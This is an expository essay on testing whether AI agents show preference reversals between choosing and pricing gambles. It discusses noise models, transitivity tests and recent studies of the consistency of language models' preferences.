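The tester should ask the agent three questions about each pair of gambles, each in a fresh call: which gamble it would choose, the lowest price at which it would sell the P-bet, and the lowest price at which it would sell the D-bet. The tester should ask the choice question with the gambles listed in both orders.

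A model may handle "0.15" and "3 in 20" differently, so a reversal should appear with both formats before anyone attributes it to the agent's preferences. Ownership can also affect the comparison, because people often ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it. A selling price presupposes that the agent owns the gamble, but an ordinary choice does not. To remove this difference, one version of the choice question should tell the agent that it already owns both gambles and ask which it would keep.

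Some pairs should include one gamble that is clearly better, such as a 90% chance of $400 against an 80% chance of $350. An agent that chooses or prices these wrongly has probably misread the question, and its other answers mean little. If it handles them correctly but still reverses on the main pairs, the problem is in how it trades off odds against prizes.

The researcher must also decide in advance how close two prices can be and still count as equal. A tolerance of 25 cents is reasonable when prizes run from $10 to $30. For the firm's leads, an agent that rounds to the nearest $25 might price A at $350 and B at $375 even if it values them almost equally.

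The agent can reveal its certainty equivalent through a list of choices between the gamble and rising sure amounts, instead of naming a price. Both tasks then consist of choices, but the agent may still choose differently in a list than when it faces the same choice alone. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) describes a small literature that tests people for this difference. Asking a model a few of the list's questions in separate calls would test for it.

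### A measure of disagreement

Let a be the share of calls in which the agent chooses the P-bet, and b the probability that it prices the P-bet higher, with ties counting as half. If we pair a random choice with a random pair of prices, the probability that they disagree is

rate = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b.

The first term is the classic reversal, in which the agent chooses the P-bet but prices the D-bet higher. The second is the opposite reversal, in which the agent chooses the D-bet but prices the P-bet higher. Suppose the agent chooses the P-bet in 80% of calls and prices it higher in 35%. The classic term is then 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.52, the opposite term is 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.07, and the total reversal rate is 0.59.

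A high rate doesn't prove that choosing and pricing favour different gambles. An agent that flips one coin to choose and another to decide which price is higher has a = b = 0.50. Its rate is also 0.50, although neither procedure favours either gamble. A second figure deals with this:

lower bound = |a − b|.

In the first example the bound is 0.45. Out of 100 answers of each kind, the model chooses the P-bet 80 times but prices it higher only 35 times. However we pair the answers, at least 45 choices of the P-bet must be paired with a higher price for the D-bet. For the two coin flips the bound is zero.

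In small samples, errors in estimating a and b tend to push the bound up, because it is an absolute value. With ten choices and ten prices for each gamble, an agent that flipped coins would have an average estimated bound of about 0.16 instead of zero. The classic rate minus the opposite rate avoids this problem because it equals a − b with its sign, so the estimation errors tend to cancel across many pairs.

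Ties can create a more serious distortion. Suppose an agent works out the expected values, prices both gambles at $3.95 and always picks the P-bet because it has to pick one. Its choices and prices are consistent because it is indifferent between the gambles, but counting each tie as half sets b at 0.50. With a = 1, the rate and the bound are then both 0.50. A researcher can guard against this by reporting ties separately, or by adding a small bonus to the D-bet to check for indifference.

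Rates from this formula are not directly comparable with the human ones either. In the third roulette experiment, students chose the P-bet 57% of the time and priced it higher 30% of the time. The formula turns these shares into a rate of 0.53, but the students' choices and prices actually disagreed only 37% of the time. Each student gave both answers, and those who chose a P-bet were more likely to price it higher. The formula leaves out this link because it pairs choices and prices at random. Fresh calls to a model have no such link, since no choice call is matched with a particular pricing call.

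### Four models in May 2026

In May 2026 a forum post reported an experiment that applied this measure to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The author preregistered the design and shared the code, but described the accompanying preprint as a work in progress and asked readers to criticise the method.

The test used 28 pairs of a P-bet and a D-bet, and eight pairs in which one gamble dominated the other. For every pair, each of the four models answered the choice question and the two selling-price questions in three formats: decimal probabilities, fractions, and decimals with the choice worded in terms of ownership. Each model answered every question ten times in each format at both its provider's lowest and highest reasoning settings, for a total of 25,920 calls. The largest prizes ranged from $10.04 to $32.65, and prices within 25 cents of each other counted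 as ties.

The table gives averages over the four models for the 28 main pairs, in the format with plain decimals.

| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose P-bet, priced D-bet higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose D-bet, priced P-bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Lower bound | 34.2% | 27.1% |

The rate of 48.4% is close to the 50% that random answers would give, but the other figures in the column do not fit random answering. Classic reversals were about four times as common as the opposite kind, a difference of 29.4 percentage points. At the highest setting, the difference was still 20.1 points. Inconsistency on the dominance pairs was low, so the models could compare gambles when they did not have to weigh odds against prizes.

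More reasoning lowered the rate in all four models, most in Claude and least in GPT-5.5. The average fell by 17.7 points, but the lower bound fell by only 7.1. The other 10.6 points came from answers that varied less from call to call. In other words, the models at their highest setting had become a good deal steadier, while much of the conflict between what they chose and how they priced remained. (Why reasoning helps at all is a question about causes, and this experiment can't settle it, because a provider's reasoning setting may change several things at once.)

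Several ordinary explanations for the results are unlikely. No model refused outright, the program could read all but nine answers, each gamble came first equally often, and the author interleaved the calls to different providers. Answers at the highest setting were about ten times as long on average (452 tokens against 47), which may have contributed to the improvement. But length cannot fully explain it, because Gemini became more consistent while its visible answers got slightly shorter.

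Ties are a bigger worry, because the experiment split them evenly and many of its pairs had nearly equal expected values. A model with room to calculate may well price both gambles at their expected value and then pick the safer one, which the measure would count as half a reversal. This could have inflated the result, particularly at the highest setting. Someone repeating the experiment could check this by counting the ties and separately reporting the pairs with clearly different expected values.

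Ten answers per question are also too few to draw conclusions about how one model handles one pair. The averages are more reliable because each covers 112 combinations of model and pair. But all 28 pairs share the same abstract form, so the result may not carry over to an agent doing practical work, such as pricing sales leads.

### Stated payments that do not add up

People who use an agent to shop or negotiate often want it to estimate how much something is worth to them. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether these estimates agree with each other. They gave models a short description of a customer, such as someone who wants a low fare above all, and then asked questions about flights, apartments or hotel rooms rather than gambles.

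In one question, the model gave the most the customer would pay for an item. In the other, it saw two items with their list prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change to make the customer indifferent between them. The two kinds of answer should match. Suppose a model estimates that the customer would pay up to $300 for a flight listed at $220, and up to $480 for one listed at $360. The flights are then worth $80 and $120 more than they cost, so the customer would be indifferent if the second price rose by $40. If the model's direct answer is $10, the two results differ by $30. If it is −$10, the second price would have to fall, which means the customer should book the first flight, while the earlier estimates favor the second.

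A second test compared the direct answer for two options with the sum of the answers along a chain linking them. If a $20 price change balances A and B, and a $15 change balances B and C, then a $35 change should balance A and C.

Ford and colleagues asked each of six models 300 questions, repeating each question 15 times with a new call each time. They compared direct answers with maximum prices for 48 pairs of offers, and with chains for 96. In the table, a mismatch is a difference whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The definition of an opposite preference is stricter and requires both estimates to differ significantly from zero in opposite directions.

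| Model | Mismatch with maximum prices | Opposite preference | Mismatch with chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | 12.5% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77% | 8.3% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 2.1% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 65% | 4.2% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 10.4% | 55% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 42% | 2.1% | 6% |

To measure the size of the problem, the researchers gave each item the dollar value that best fitted all of a model's answers about one customer. Even then, the typical error was 2% to 6% of the list price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. Qwen had the fewest mismatches in the table but the largest errors for flights and hotels. Its answers probably varied more between calls, which would make a mismatch harder to detect. A firm that chose the model with the fewest significant mismatches could therefore end up with the noisiest one.

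Large errors in dollars rarely changed which hotel a model favoured. Across all six models, only one of the 72 hotel comparisons produced opposite preferences, compared with 12 of 108 for flights. The hotel rooms ranged from half a star to five stars and from $100 to $1,000 a night, so a model could be far off in its valuation and still favour the same room. Most of these inconsistencies would be harmless for an agent that only has to book something, but they would matter for one that bids or bargains, because it has to decide on a dollar amount.

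Longer chains produced larger errors. In a small additional test, the researchers split a change in apartment size or flight time into steps. GPT-OSS 120B's chained answer differed from its direct one by an average of 8% of the list price with two steps and 36% with 16. The other models' errors at 16 steps were between 11% and 17%. The test used only four such changes, so it doesn't establish how fast errors grow in general.

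Every answer in the study was a dollar amount, so it reveals less about how choosing differs from pricing than its subject suggests. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View* instead inferred dollar values from a model's choices between hotel rooms. Asking the same model both kinds of question about the same rooms would extend the test for preference reversals to ordinary purchases. Ford and colleagues used only one wording for each question, so some of the mismatches they found may come from the wording. They also assumed that a dollar is worth the same to the customer however much she has already spent, which may not be true for someone close to her budget limit.

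### Why choices and prices might differ

The oldest explanation, which psychologists call scale compatibility, is that the form of the answer draws attention to information in the same form. Prices and prizes are both amounts of money. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that a person pricing a gamble starts from the amount to win and adjusts downwards for the odds, but not far enough. A P-bet needs almost no adjustment, so its price comes out about right, while a D-bet needs a large one, so its price stays too high. Choosing between gambles provides no such starting point. One student in their third experiment, when pressed to defend a price, said he had looked at the odds when choosing and at the points when bidding. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, their later study of casino patrons, reports reversals for unfavourable bets as well as favourable ones, and again points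 to the match between the response and the information in the gamble.

To test this on a model, a researcher can change the units of the answer. If answering in dollars makes the model give more weight to prizes, answering in percentages should make it give more weight to odds. The researcher can also replace the money prizes with something else, such as free months of a software subscription, so that a dollar price no longer matches the units of anything in the gamble. Reversals should then become rarer. If the model's existing answers show that its prices rise with the size of the prize when expected value stays fixed, but that it does not choose larger prizes more often, it shows the same pattern as the people in the 49-pair experiment.

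Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, offer a different account, in which people have stable preferences but find some comparisons hard. Comparing two options is easy when one is better in every respect, and gets harder as the advantages on each side grow relative to the overall difference in value. When people find it hard to compare a gamble with the prices on a list, their answers move towards the middle of the list.

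Choices and prices can disagree when a person compares a 94% chance of $4.75 with a 19% chance of $23.50. Both gambles have an expected value of about $4.47, so a risk-averse person should choose the first. The first gamble is almost a sure payment, which makes it easy to compare with sums of money, so its price stays close to its true value. The second is harder to compare with a sure sum, and its price can lie anywhere between zero and $23.50. Its price drifts up toward the middle of that range, $11.75. As a result, the person prices the second gamble above the first, although she prefers the first.

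The account predicts that different units could remove the reversal. Suppose the person names the chance of winning $24 that she would value as much as the gamble, instead of a sum of money. The 19% chance of $23.50 is now easy to value because it closely resembles a chance of winning $24. For the 94% chance of $4.75, which is now hard to value, her answer can lie anywhere between 0% and 94%, so the drift raises the value she gives this safer gamble.

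Shubatt and Yang tested this with 151 people, who chose between safer and riskier gambles and also valued each gamble separately. People were randomly assigned to give their valuations either in money or in chances of winning $24. In direct choices, most people took the safer gamble. Valuations in money were higher on average for the riskier gambles, which is the usual reversal. Valuations in chances were higher for the safer gambles, in line with the choices, so the overall reversal disappeared. Medians showed the same pattern, which suggests that a few extreme answers didn't cause it.

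This result also fits scale compatibility, because asking for a probability could favour the safer gamble by drawing attention to the odds, without making any comparison easier. The best evidence for the difficulty explanation comes from people's ratings of their own doubt. They reported 56% more doubt about the riskier gambles than the safer ones when valuing them in money, but 16% less when valuing them in probabilities. People with more doubt also reversed more often, by about 16 percentage points, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065).

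With a model, a researcher can separate the two accounts more directly by keeping the answers in dollars and changing the list. If the list for the $23.50 gamble stops at $10, its middle falls from about $12 to $5. Drift towards the middle should then lower the price, even among answers that would have fitted on the short list. Scale compatibility gives no reason to expect a change. The spread of a model's prices over repeated calls could replace a person's reported doubt. If difficulty is the cause, prices in dollars should vary more for D-bets, and answers in probabilities should vary more for P-bets.

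A model may also recognise the problem from its training data. Decades of papers and textbooks describe preference reversals, often using the same few gambles, and a model trained on them could reproduce the human pattern without weighing the options. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that answers to preference questions became more human-like as models grew larger or more advanced, which imitation would explain. Recognition could also reduce reversals, if a model that spots the test calculates expected values with unusual care.

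Testers can check whether an agent is responding to gambles it recognizes from textbooks by presenting problems with the same structure as sales leads, insurance renewals or bids for a repair contract, using figures that do not come from any published experiment. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), a study of where models' biases come from, goes further and uses two invented currencies. If reversals occur with the textbook gambles but not with the disguised versions, recognition is probably the cause. But a disguise can also change the problem. For example, an agent may price a large contract higher because it reasonably expects large customers to come back. Testers can reduce this risk by telling the agent that only the amounts are at stake and asking what else it took into account.

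Finally, the model may not have a single way of answering. It might rank gambles by safety on some calls and by prize on others, answering consistently with whichever ranking it uses, and the wording of the question might change how often it uses each one. Such a model could produce the same a and b as one with a fixed preference and a distorted way of setting prices. The shares alone aren't enough to distinguish the two models, because they don't show which answers came from the same ranking.

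## Telling a reversal from random error or mixed preferences

An agent can show the classic pattern of preference reversals without having one. Suppose that an agent always prefers the P-bet. When it chooses, it picks the wrong gamble 5% of the time. When it prices the gambles, its errors put the two prices in the wrong order 25% of the time. Pairing its choices with its prices at random gives these shares:

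| | Prices P-bet higher (75%) | Prices D-bet higher (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses P-bet (95%) | 71.25% | 23.75% |
| Chooses D-bet (5%) | 3.75% | 1.25% |

The agent favours the P-bet in both tasks, choosing it in 95% of pairings and pricing it higher in 75%. Errors move both shares towards one half, and here they move the pricing share further. As a result, the agent chooses the P-bet but prices the D-bet higher in 23.75% of pairings, and does the opposite in 3.75%. The classic pattern is therefore about six times as common as its opposite, and the lower bound, |a − b|, is 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20. So neither a lopsided pattern nor a positive lower bound proves a reversal.

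The same explanation could fit the May 2026 experiment on four commercial models. At the highest reasoning setting, the models averaged 25.4% classic reversals and 5.3% of the opposite kind. A noisy agent that prefers the P-bet would produce almost exactly those figures if it chose the P-bet in 93% of calls and priced it higher in 73%. At the lowest setting, the averages were 38.9% and 9.5%, which match an agent that chose the P-bet 82% of the time and priced it higher 52% of the time. That agent could also always prefer the P-bet but make more errors in pricing than in choosing.

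The same averages could also come from real reversals. If the models completely reversed on a quarter of the pairs and were consistent on the rest, the classic rate would again be about 25%. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how many of the ten choices went to the P-bet for each of the 112 combinations of model and pair, along with all twenty prices, with ties marked. Noisy prices would give most combinations a choice share near 93% and a pricing share near 73%, whereas real reversals would give some of them a choice share well above one half and a pricing share well below it.

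A fair coin gives eight or more heads in ten tosses 5.5% of the time, so a model must choose the P-bet at least nine times out of ten to show a clear majority at the 5% level. A practical approach is to pick the combinations that look most like reversals in the existing data, then run a hundred or more new calls on each.

### Which side of one half

In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, the economist Ted O'Donoghue and three colleagues work out what a stable preference predicts when answers contain errors. Suppose the sales agent values lead B at $360 and the owner offers a sure $400 instead. When choosing, the agent acts as if B were worth $360 plus a random error. If errors are equally likely to be too high or too low, they exceed +$40 less than half the time, so the agent usually takes the $400. When pricing, the agent states $360 plus a different random error,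 so by the same reasoning its price is usually below $400.

The agent may choose the $400 over B in 95% of choices but price B below $400 in only 55% of calls. This gap is consistent with stable preferences and symmetric errors, which require only that both shares fall on the same side of 50%. The shares must be equal only if the errors have the same distribution in both tasks, and O'Donoghue and colleagues see no general reason to expect that.

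The condition applies to each person separately, so a group can violate it even if every member satisfies it. Suppose half of a group prefers the safer option and always chooses it, but prices so erratically that it prices the safer option higher only half the time. The other half prefers the riskier option and always prices it higher, but chooses at random. Then 75% of the group's choices favour the safer option, but only 25% of its prices do. If errors can differ between people, the two shares can be up to 50 percentage points apart. The stricter condition applies to the group as well if tastes are spread symmetrically around the average and are unrelated to the size of people's errors.

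O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these conditions to two collections of human experiments. The first has 323 experiments from the earlier literature, nearly all on preference reversals. The second has 424 experiments from two recent studies in which the same people both made choices and gave valuations. Each row of the table gives the share of experiments with that result.

| Result | 323 earlier experiments | 424 recent experiments |
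|---|---|---|
| Safer option more popular in choices than in valuations | 72% | 80% |
| That difference is statistically significant | 56% | 56% |
| Shares fall on opposite sides of one half | 45% | 23% |
| Opposite sides, beyond sampling error | 20% | 12% |
| More than 0.5 apart, beyond sampling error | 3% | 0% |

The usual test checks whether the shares are equal, and it finds an inconsistency in more than half of the experiments. Under the same-side condition, only 12% to 20% of the experiments are clearly incompatible with stable preferences.

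The recent experiments gave a different result when the researchers linked each person's choices to that person's own valuations. They sorted the 68,448 pairs of answers into 84 groupings, each built around one valuation task, and assumed that tastes and errors follow normal distributions. The average preference differed between choosing and valuing in 77% or 82% of the groupings, depending on the estimation method. But the direction of the difference varied, with people more cautious when choosing in about half the groupings and more cautious when valuing in the other half. They tended to be more cautious when choosing if they compared a sure amount with a two-outcome gamble, and more cautious when valuing if the gamble had three outcomes.

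The same data passed the weak test 88% of the time but failed the strong one about 80% of the time, so passing the same-side test is poor evidence that preferences are stable. Some of the failures may reflect the strong test's assumption that valuations are normally distributed, since valuations in these experiments were skewed. Either way, the classic human pattern, in which choosing makes people more cautious, is less general than decades of simple comparisons suggested.

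The estimates also suggest that people's choices are noisier than their valuations, the reverse of the opening example. Noise then produces the classic pattern when people really prefer the D-bet. If they price the P-bet higher 10% of the time but choose it 35% of the time because their choices are noisier, classic reversals outnumber the opposite kind by almost five to one. A tester therefore has to measure the noise in both tasks, rather than assume which is noisier.

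### Applying the condition to one model

Most of the paper compares a gamble with a sure amount, but the standard reversal test uses separate prices for two gambles. An appendix extends the same-side condition to two gambles. In that case, the difference between the two pricing errors must be symmetric. It will be if the errors are independent and either each is symmetric or both have the same shape.

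Prices for a P-bet and a D-bet may meet neither requirement. A sensible price for lead A can't exceed its $400 prize, but a price for lead B could be too high by as much as $2,000. Suppose the agent always prices A at $350, and prices B at $360 in 60% of calls and $310 in the other 40%. B's average price is only $340, but B is priced higher than A most of the time. If the agent chooses by average price, it picks A, so A's share is above one half in choices and below one half in price comparisons. The tester should therefore look at the full distribution of prices and check whether the average and the median rank the gambles in the same order.

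If the shares fall on opposite sides of one half, the agent cannot have both fixed values and symmetric errors. It may lack a stable preference, or it may have one and systematically overprice D-bets. Placing a sure amount between the two prices, as described earlier, can help to tell which.

Researchers rarely have enough repeated answers from one person to test the condition directly, but they can ask a model the same question hundreds of times. O'Donoghue and colleagues' test rejects stable preferences if the two shares are on opposite sides of one half and each differs significantly from it, with a z-score above 1.645. The agent in the earlier example chose the P-bet in 80% of calls and priced it higher in 35%. With a hundred choices and a hundred pairs of prices, the z-scores are 7.5 and 3.1, so the test rejects stable preferences. With ten of each, they are only 2.4 and 1.0, and the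 test is inconclusive. Each price should appear in only one pair, because reusing prices would make the sample seem larger than it is.

Pooling the answers from several wordings creates the same problem as pooling people. Under one wording, an agent might always choose the P-bet but be equally likely to price either bet higher. Under another, it might choose at random but always price the D-bet higher. In the pooled answers, it would choose the P-bet 75% of the time and price it higher 25% of the time, although neither wording produced a reversal. So the tester should apply the condition to each wording separately and count how many wordings violate it.

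### Estimating error from repeated questions

Another approach is to measure how often people contradict themselves within one task. The true-and-error model assumes that a person has a true preference that stays fixed during a session, and that each answer misreports it with probability e, independently of the other answers. If the experimenter asks the same question twice in a session, the answers disagree when exactly one of them is an error:

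P(disagree) = e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e).

If people answer 18% of repeated questions differently the second time, then 2e(1 − e) = 0.18 and e = 0.10. The equation has a second solution, 0.90, but the model's assumption that people are right more often than wrong rules it out.

The experimenter can estimate separate error rates for choosing and pricing, and check whether errors of that size explain the reversals. Two people can give single answers that look identical for different reasons. The first, like the agent in the opening example, always prefers the P-bet but makes errors 5% of the time when choosing and 25% of the time when pricing. The second also prefers the P-bet whenever she chooses, with 5% errors, and never makes a pricing error, but in a quarter of her sessions she truly favours the D-bet when pricing.

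| | Noisy pricer | Occasional reverser |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses P-bet, prices D-bet higher | 23.75% | 23.75% |
| Chooses D-bet, prices P-bet higher | 3.75% | 3.75% |
| Two rounds of pricing disagree | 37.5% | 0% |
| Same classic reversal in both rounds | 5.6% | 22.6% |

An accidental reversal seldom happens twice in a row, whereas a real one usually does. Telling them apart requires the combinations of answers within each session, because the overall shares for choosing and pricing can't show whether a reversal was repeated.

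The psychologists Michael Birnbaum and Michel Regenwetter have long disagreed about whether researchers need those combinations. Regenwetter and his colleagues tested whether people's choices could come from a mixture of consistent rankings, using only the share of choices for each pair of options. Their test treated repeated answers to the same question as independent draws. Birnbaum objected that people may keep one preference for part of a session and then switch to another, which would make nearby answers agree more often than independent draws. He reported signs of such dependence in the group's data. Regenwetter's group replied that Birnbaum's tests had unknown false-alarm rates and gave results that did not replicate for the same participants.

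Choice shares can hide circular preferences. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in half of her sessions, and the reverse in the other half. Her preferences are circular in every session, but overall each option beats each of the others half the time, as it would if she switched equally often between one consistent ranking and its reverse. We could detect the circularity only by comparing her answers within a session.

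### What fresh calls cannot show

Fresh calls are independent, as Regenwetter's test assumes, but they remove the information that the true-and-error model needs. If an agent chooses the P-bet with probability p, two fresh calls disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), whatever the reason for the variation. If p is 90%, for example, they disagree 18% of the time, whether the agent always prefers the P-bet but errs in a tenth of its calls, or never errs but prefers the D-bet in a tenth of them. Repeating the question only makes the estimate of p more precise. With fresh calls, the two columns of the last table would be identical.

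Asking twice in one conversation would link the answers, but any copying of the first answer would distort the estimated error rate. Suppose the agent always prefers the P-bet, has a 10% error rate, and copies its first answer half the time. The disagreement rate falls from 18% to 9%, so the formula gives an error rate of 4.7%. That is too low to account for the 10% of answers in which the agent chose the D-bet. The model would therefore estimate that the agent truly prefers the D-bet in about 6% of conversations, when the true share is zero.

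Fresh calls can make two consistent rankings look like a reversal. Suppose the sales agent is cautious in 60% of calls, when it values lead A at $300 and lead B at $250. In the other 40% it aims for growth and values A at $100 and B at $350. It always answers according to its current values, so it chooses A in 60% of calls. But the owner asks for the two prices in separate calls, and A's price is higher only when both calls are cautious, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The agent therefore usually chooses A but usually prices B higher, although it never contradicts itself within a call.

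A tester could identify this agent from its prices, which fall into two clusters for each lead. Asking for both prices in the same call would also help, because the agent would then price A higher 60% of the time, in line with its choices. The tester should vary which lead comes first, in case the first price influences the second.

Forking a conversation can partly substitute for a session with a human participant. The researcher asks the agent to write a short note on how it will weigh odds against prizes, then forks the conversation into six copies. Two copies choose between the leads, two price lead A and two price lead B. Repeating this with fifty separately written notes would give fifty sets of linked answers for a true-and-error analysis. However, this method detects only preferences that the note fixes. If the agent forms a new ranking in each copy, the switching will look like error.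 Writing the note may also make the agent more consistent than it would be at work.

### Comparing three or more options

With at least three options, the share of fresh calls in which an agent picks one option over another can rule out some explanations. Suppose an agent picks A over B in 90% of calls and B over C in 90%. How often should it pick A over C?

If the agent has one ranking and equally noisy values for every option, it picks A over C at least 90% of the time. The difference in value between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C, so A and C should be at least as easy to compare as either of the other pairs. Strong stochastic transitivity is the general rule that an agent that usually picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. The logit rule always satisfies it.

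A mixture of rankings has more freedom. If A ranks above B in 90% of calls and B above C in 90%, then both hold in at least 80% of calls, and in all of those A ranks above C. The agent must therefore pick A over C at least 80% of the time. In general,

P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1.

Researchers call this the triangle inequality. The possible results for the third pair divide as follows.

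| Share choosing A over C | What could produce it |
|---|---|
| 90% or more | One ranking with equally noisy values |
| 80% to 90% | Several rankings, or one ranking with some values noisier than others |
| 50% to 80% | A majority ranking, but no mixture of rankings |
| Below 50% | A cycle, and no mixture of rankings |

In the last two cases, the agent's preferences must depend on which pair it sees. With other numbers, a mixture of rankings can produce a cycle. For example, an agent that uses each of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B in a third of its calls will pick A over B two-thirds of the time, and will pick B over C and C over A just as often.

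The second row needs care because even an agent with a single ranking can violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose the agent's values for A, B and C average 2, 1 and 0, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 3 for A and 0.5 for B and C. The agent will pick B over C 92% of the time but A over C only 74% of the time, because its estimate of A varies so much. A sales agent could easily behave like this if one lead came with a vague description.

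### Evidence for several rankings

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for mixtures in seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with between 7 and 35 billion parameters. In one task, the models judged which of two jokes was funnier. In another, taken from an online experiment about self-driving cars called the Moral Machine, they judged which of two people a runaway car should hit. The other two tasks had correct answers. In one, the models judged which of two US cities was larger, and in the other, which of two radioactive isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared all 1,225 pairs in four wordings and both orders, with randomly chosen letters as labels.

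To test strong stochastic transitivity, the researchers ordered the items by how often each one won. They fitted a curve that predicts the result for any pair from the gap between the two items' overall win rates, and used it to simulate 1,000 sets of answers. In nearly every case, the real answers violated strong stochastic transitivity more than the simulated ones did. The answers from GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model, formed a cycle. The model would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

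The violations remained when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately, so pooling different prompts did not cause them. Their size varied widely. The violations in Qwen 3.6 35B's answers about city populations exceeded the simulated ones by an average of only 0.02 percentage points, whereas those in OLMo 3 7B's answers about the runaway car exceeded them by about 9 points. With so many calls, even a trivial difference is statistically significant.

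Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with noise can explain the violations. But their test rules out only a single ranking with the same kind of noise for every option. An agent like the one with the vaguely described lead, which has a single ranking but noise that varies by option, would also fail the test.

They then fitted a mixture model, in which the agent first draws ranking k with probability π_k and then compares the two options using that ranking's values:

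P(i over j | ranking k) = α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(−(θ_ik − θ_jk))).

Here θ_ik is the value of option i under ranking k, and α_k is the probability that the agent flips a coin. The rest of the formula is the logit rule. The researchers allowed up to five rankings and summarised the result as an effective number of rankings, which accounts for how often the agent uses each one. Two rankings used equally often count as 2, while two used 90% and 10% of the time count as about 1.4.

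| Model | Runaway car | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

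An asterisk marks an estimate that the fitting procedure did not reach reliably. The highest estimates are also doubtful because, in tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

One ranking was enough in eight of the 28 cases, and nearly enough in a ninth. Some of those cases still had large violations of strong stochastic transitivity, so a failed transitivity test is not by itself a sign of a mixture. OLMo 3 7B's violation rate on the half-life questions was 7.7 percentage points above the simulated rate, among the largest gaps in the study, but one ranking was enough to fit its answers. GPT-OSS 20B's rate on the same questions was only 1.9 points above the simulated rate, yet fitting its answers took two rankings. Gemma 4 31B also failed the test on the runaway car, but its answers needed only one ranking.

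The better evidence comes from prediction. The researchers hid a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted each model to the rest and predicted the hidden answers. The mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains for half-lives and the runaway car and little or none for jokes and city populations. However, the single-ranking models in the comparison all gave every option the same noise level. A single ranking with a separate noise level for each option would have been a fairer comparison.

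The rankings also represent different things in different tasks. The model split human answers about the runaway car into three groups. The largest, 59%, tended to protect children and pregnant women, while another 26% protected doctors and executives at their expense. These groups seem to reflect different moral outlooks, and Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembled that of the largest group (a rank correlation of 0.68). But DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in population in two of its rankings and 41st in its most common one, which is confusion about a fact. A sales agent's two rankings of the same leads might similarly come from two estimates of the odds, which the owner could check by asking for the estimates.

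Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent evidence that the inferred rankings exist inside the models, and that correlated noise could produce similar data. Different mixtures of rankings can also produce the same shares. For example, an agent that alternates evenly between a ranking and its reverse chooses each option in every pair half the time, as does an agent that flips a coin.

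### One utility function or several

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reached a very different conclusion in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, using a set of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They reported that larger models had increasingly coherent preferences, which a single utility function could represent. In the largest models, the probability that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%, compared with 25% for a model that chose at random.

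Part of the disagreement is about the test. Avoiding cycles is a much weaker requirement than strong stochastic transitivity. An agent that uses one ranking in 70% of calls and another in 30% will have majority choices that follow the first, with no cycles at all. Mazeika and colleagues also gave each outcome its own noise level:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is the standard deviation of its noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the kind of model that can violate strong stochastic transitivity with only one ranking, so Chawla and colleagues' test does not refute it.

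The two studies also used different options. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 very different ones will often be far apart in value, so hard comparisons will be rare. The 50 people in the runaway-car task differed only in a few traits, so many more of the comparisons were close. Model size may also matter, since coherence rose with scale in *Utility Engineering*, and the largest model in the later study had 35 billion parameters. A fair comparison would fit both kinds of statistical model to the same answers and test which better predicts the held-out pairs.

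A third study suggests that neither account works for some choices. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations came from seven categories, such as physical harm, disloyalty and unfairness, which gave 21 pairs of categories. The researchers used six sets of examples at different levels of severity, each in two orders, for 12 choice sets per model and 60 in all. They took the choice shares from the probabilities each model assigned to "1" and "2" as its first token, rather than from sampled answers, so the shares had no sampling error.

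The majority choices followed a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, far more than chance would produce, since coin flips on 21 pairs would form a ranking only about once in 400 tries. But the model followed its ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2. Only 13 sets fitted a mixture of rankings.

At least 23 sets therefore had a majority ranking but could not have come from any mixture. The mixture test also covers any model that adds random noise to each option's value, because each draw ranks all the options. If a set fails the test, neither Mazeika and colleagues' utility model nor Chawla and colleagues' mixture can reproduce its probabilities exactly. Either could still be a useful approximation, because the number of failures does not measure how far each set fell outside the test's limits.

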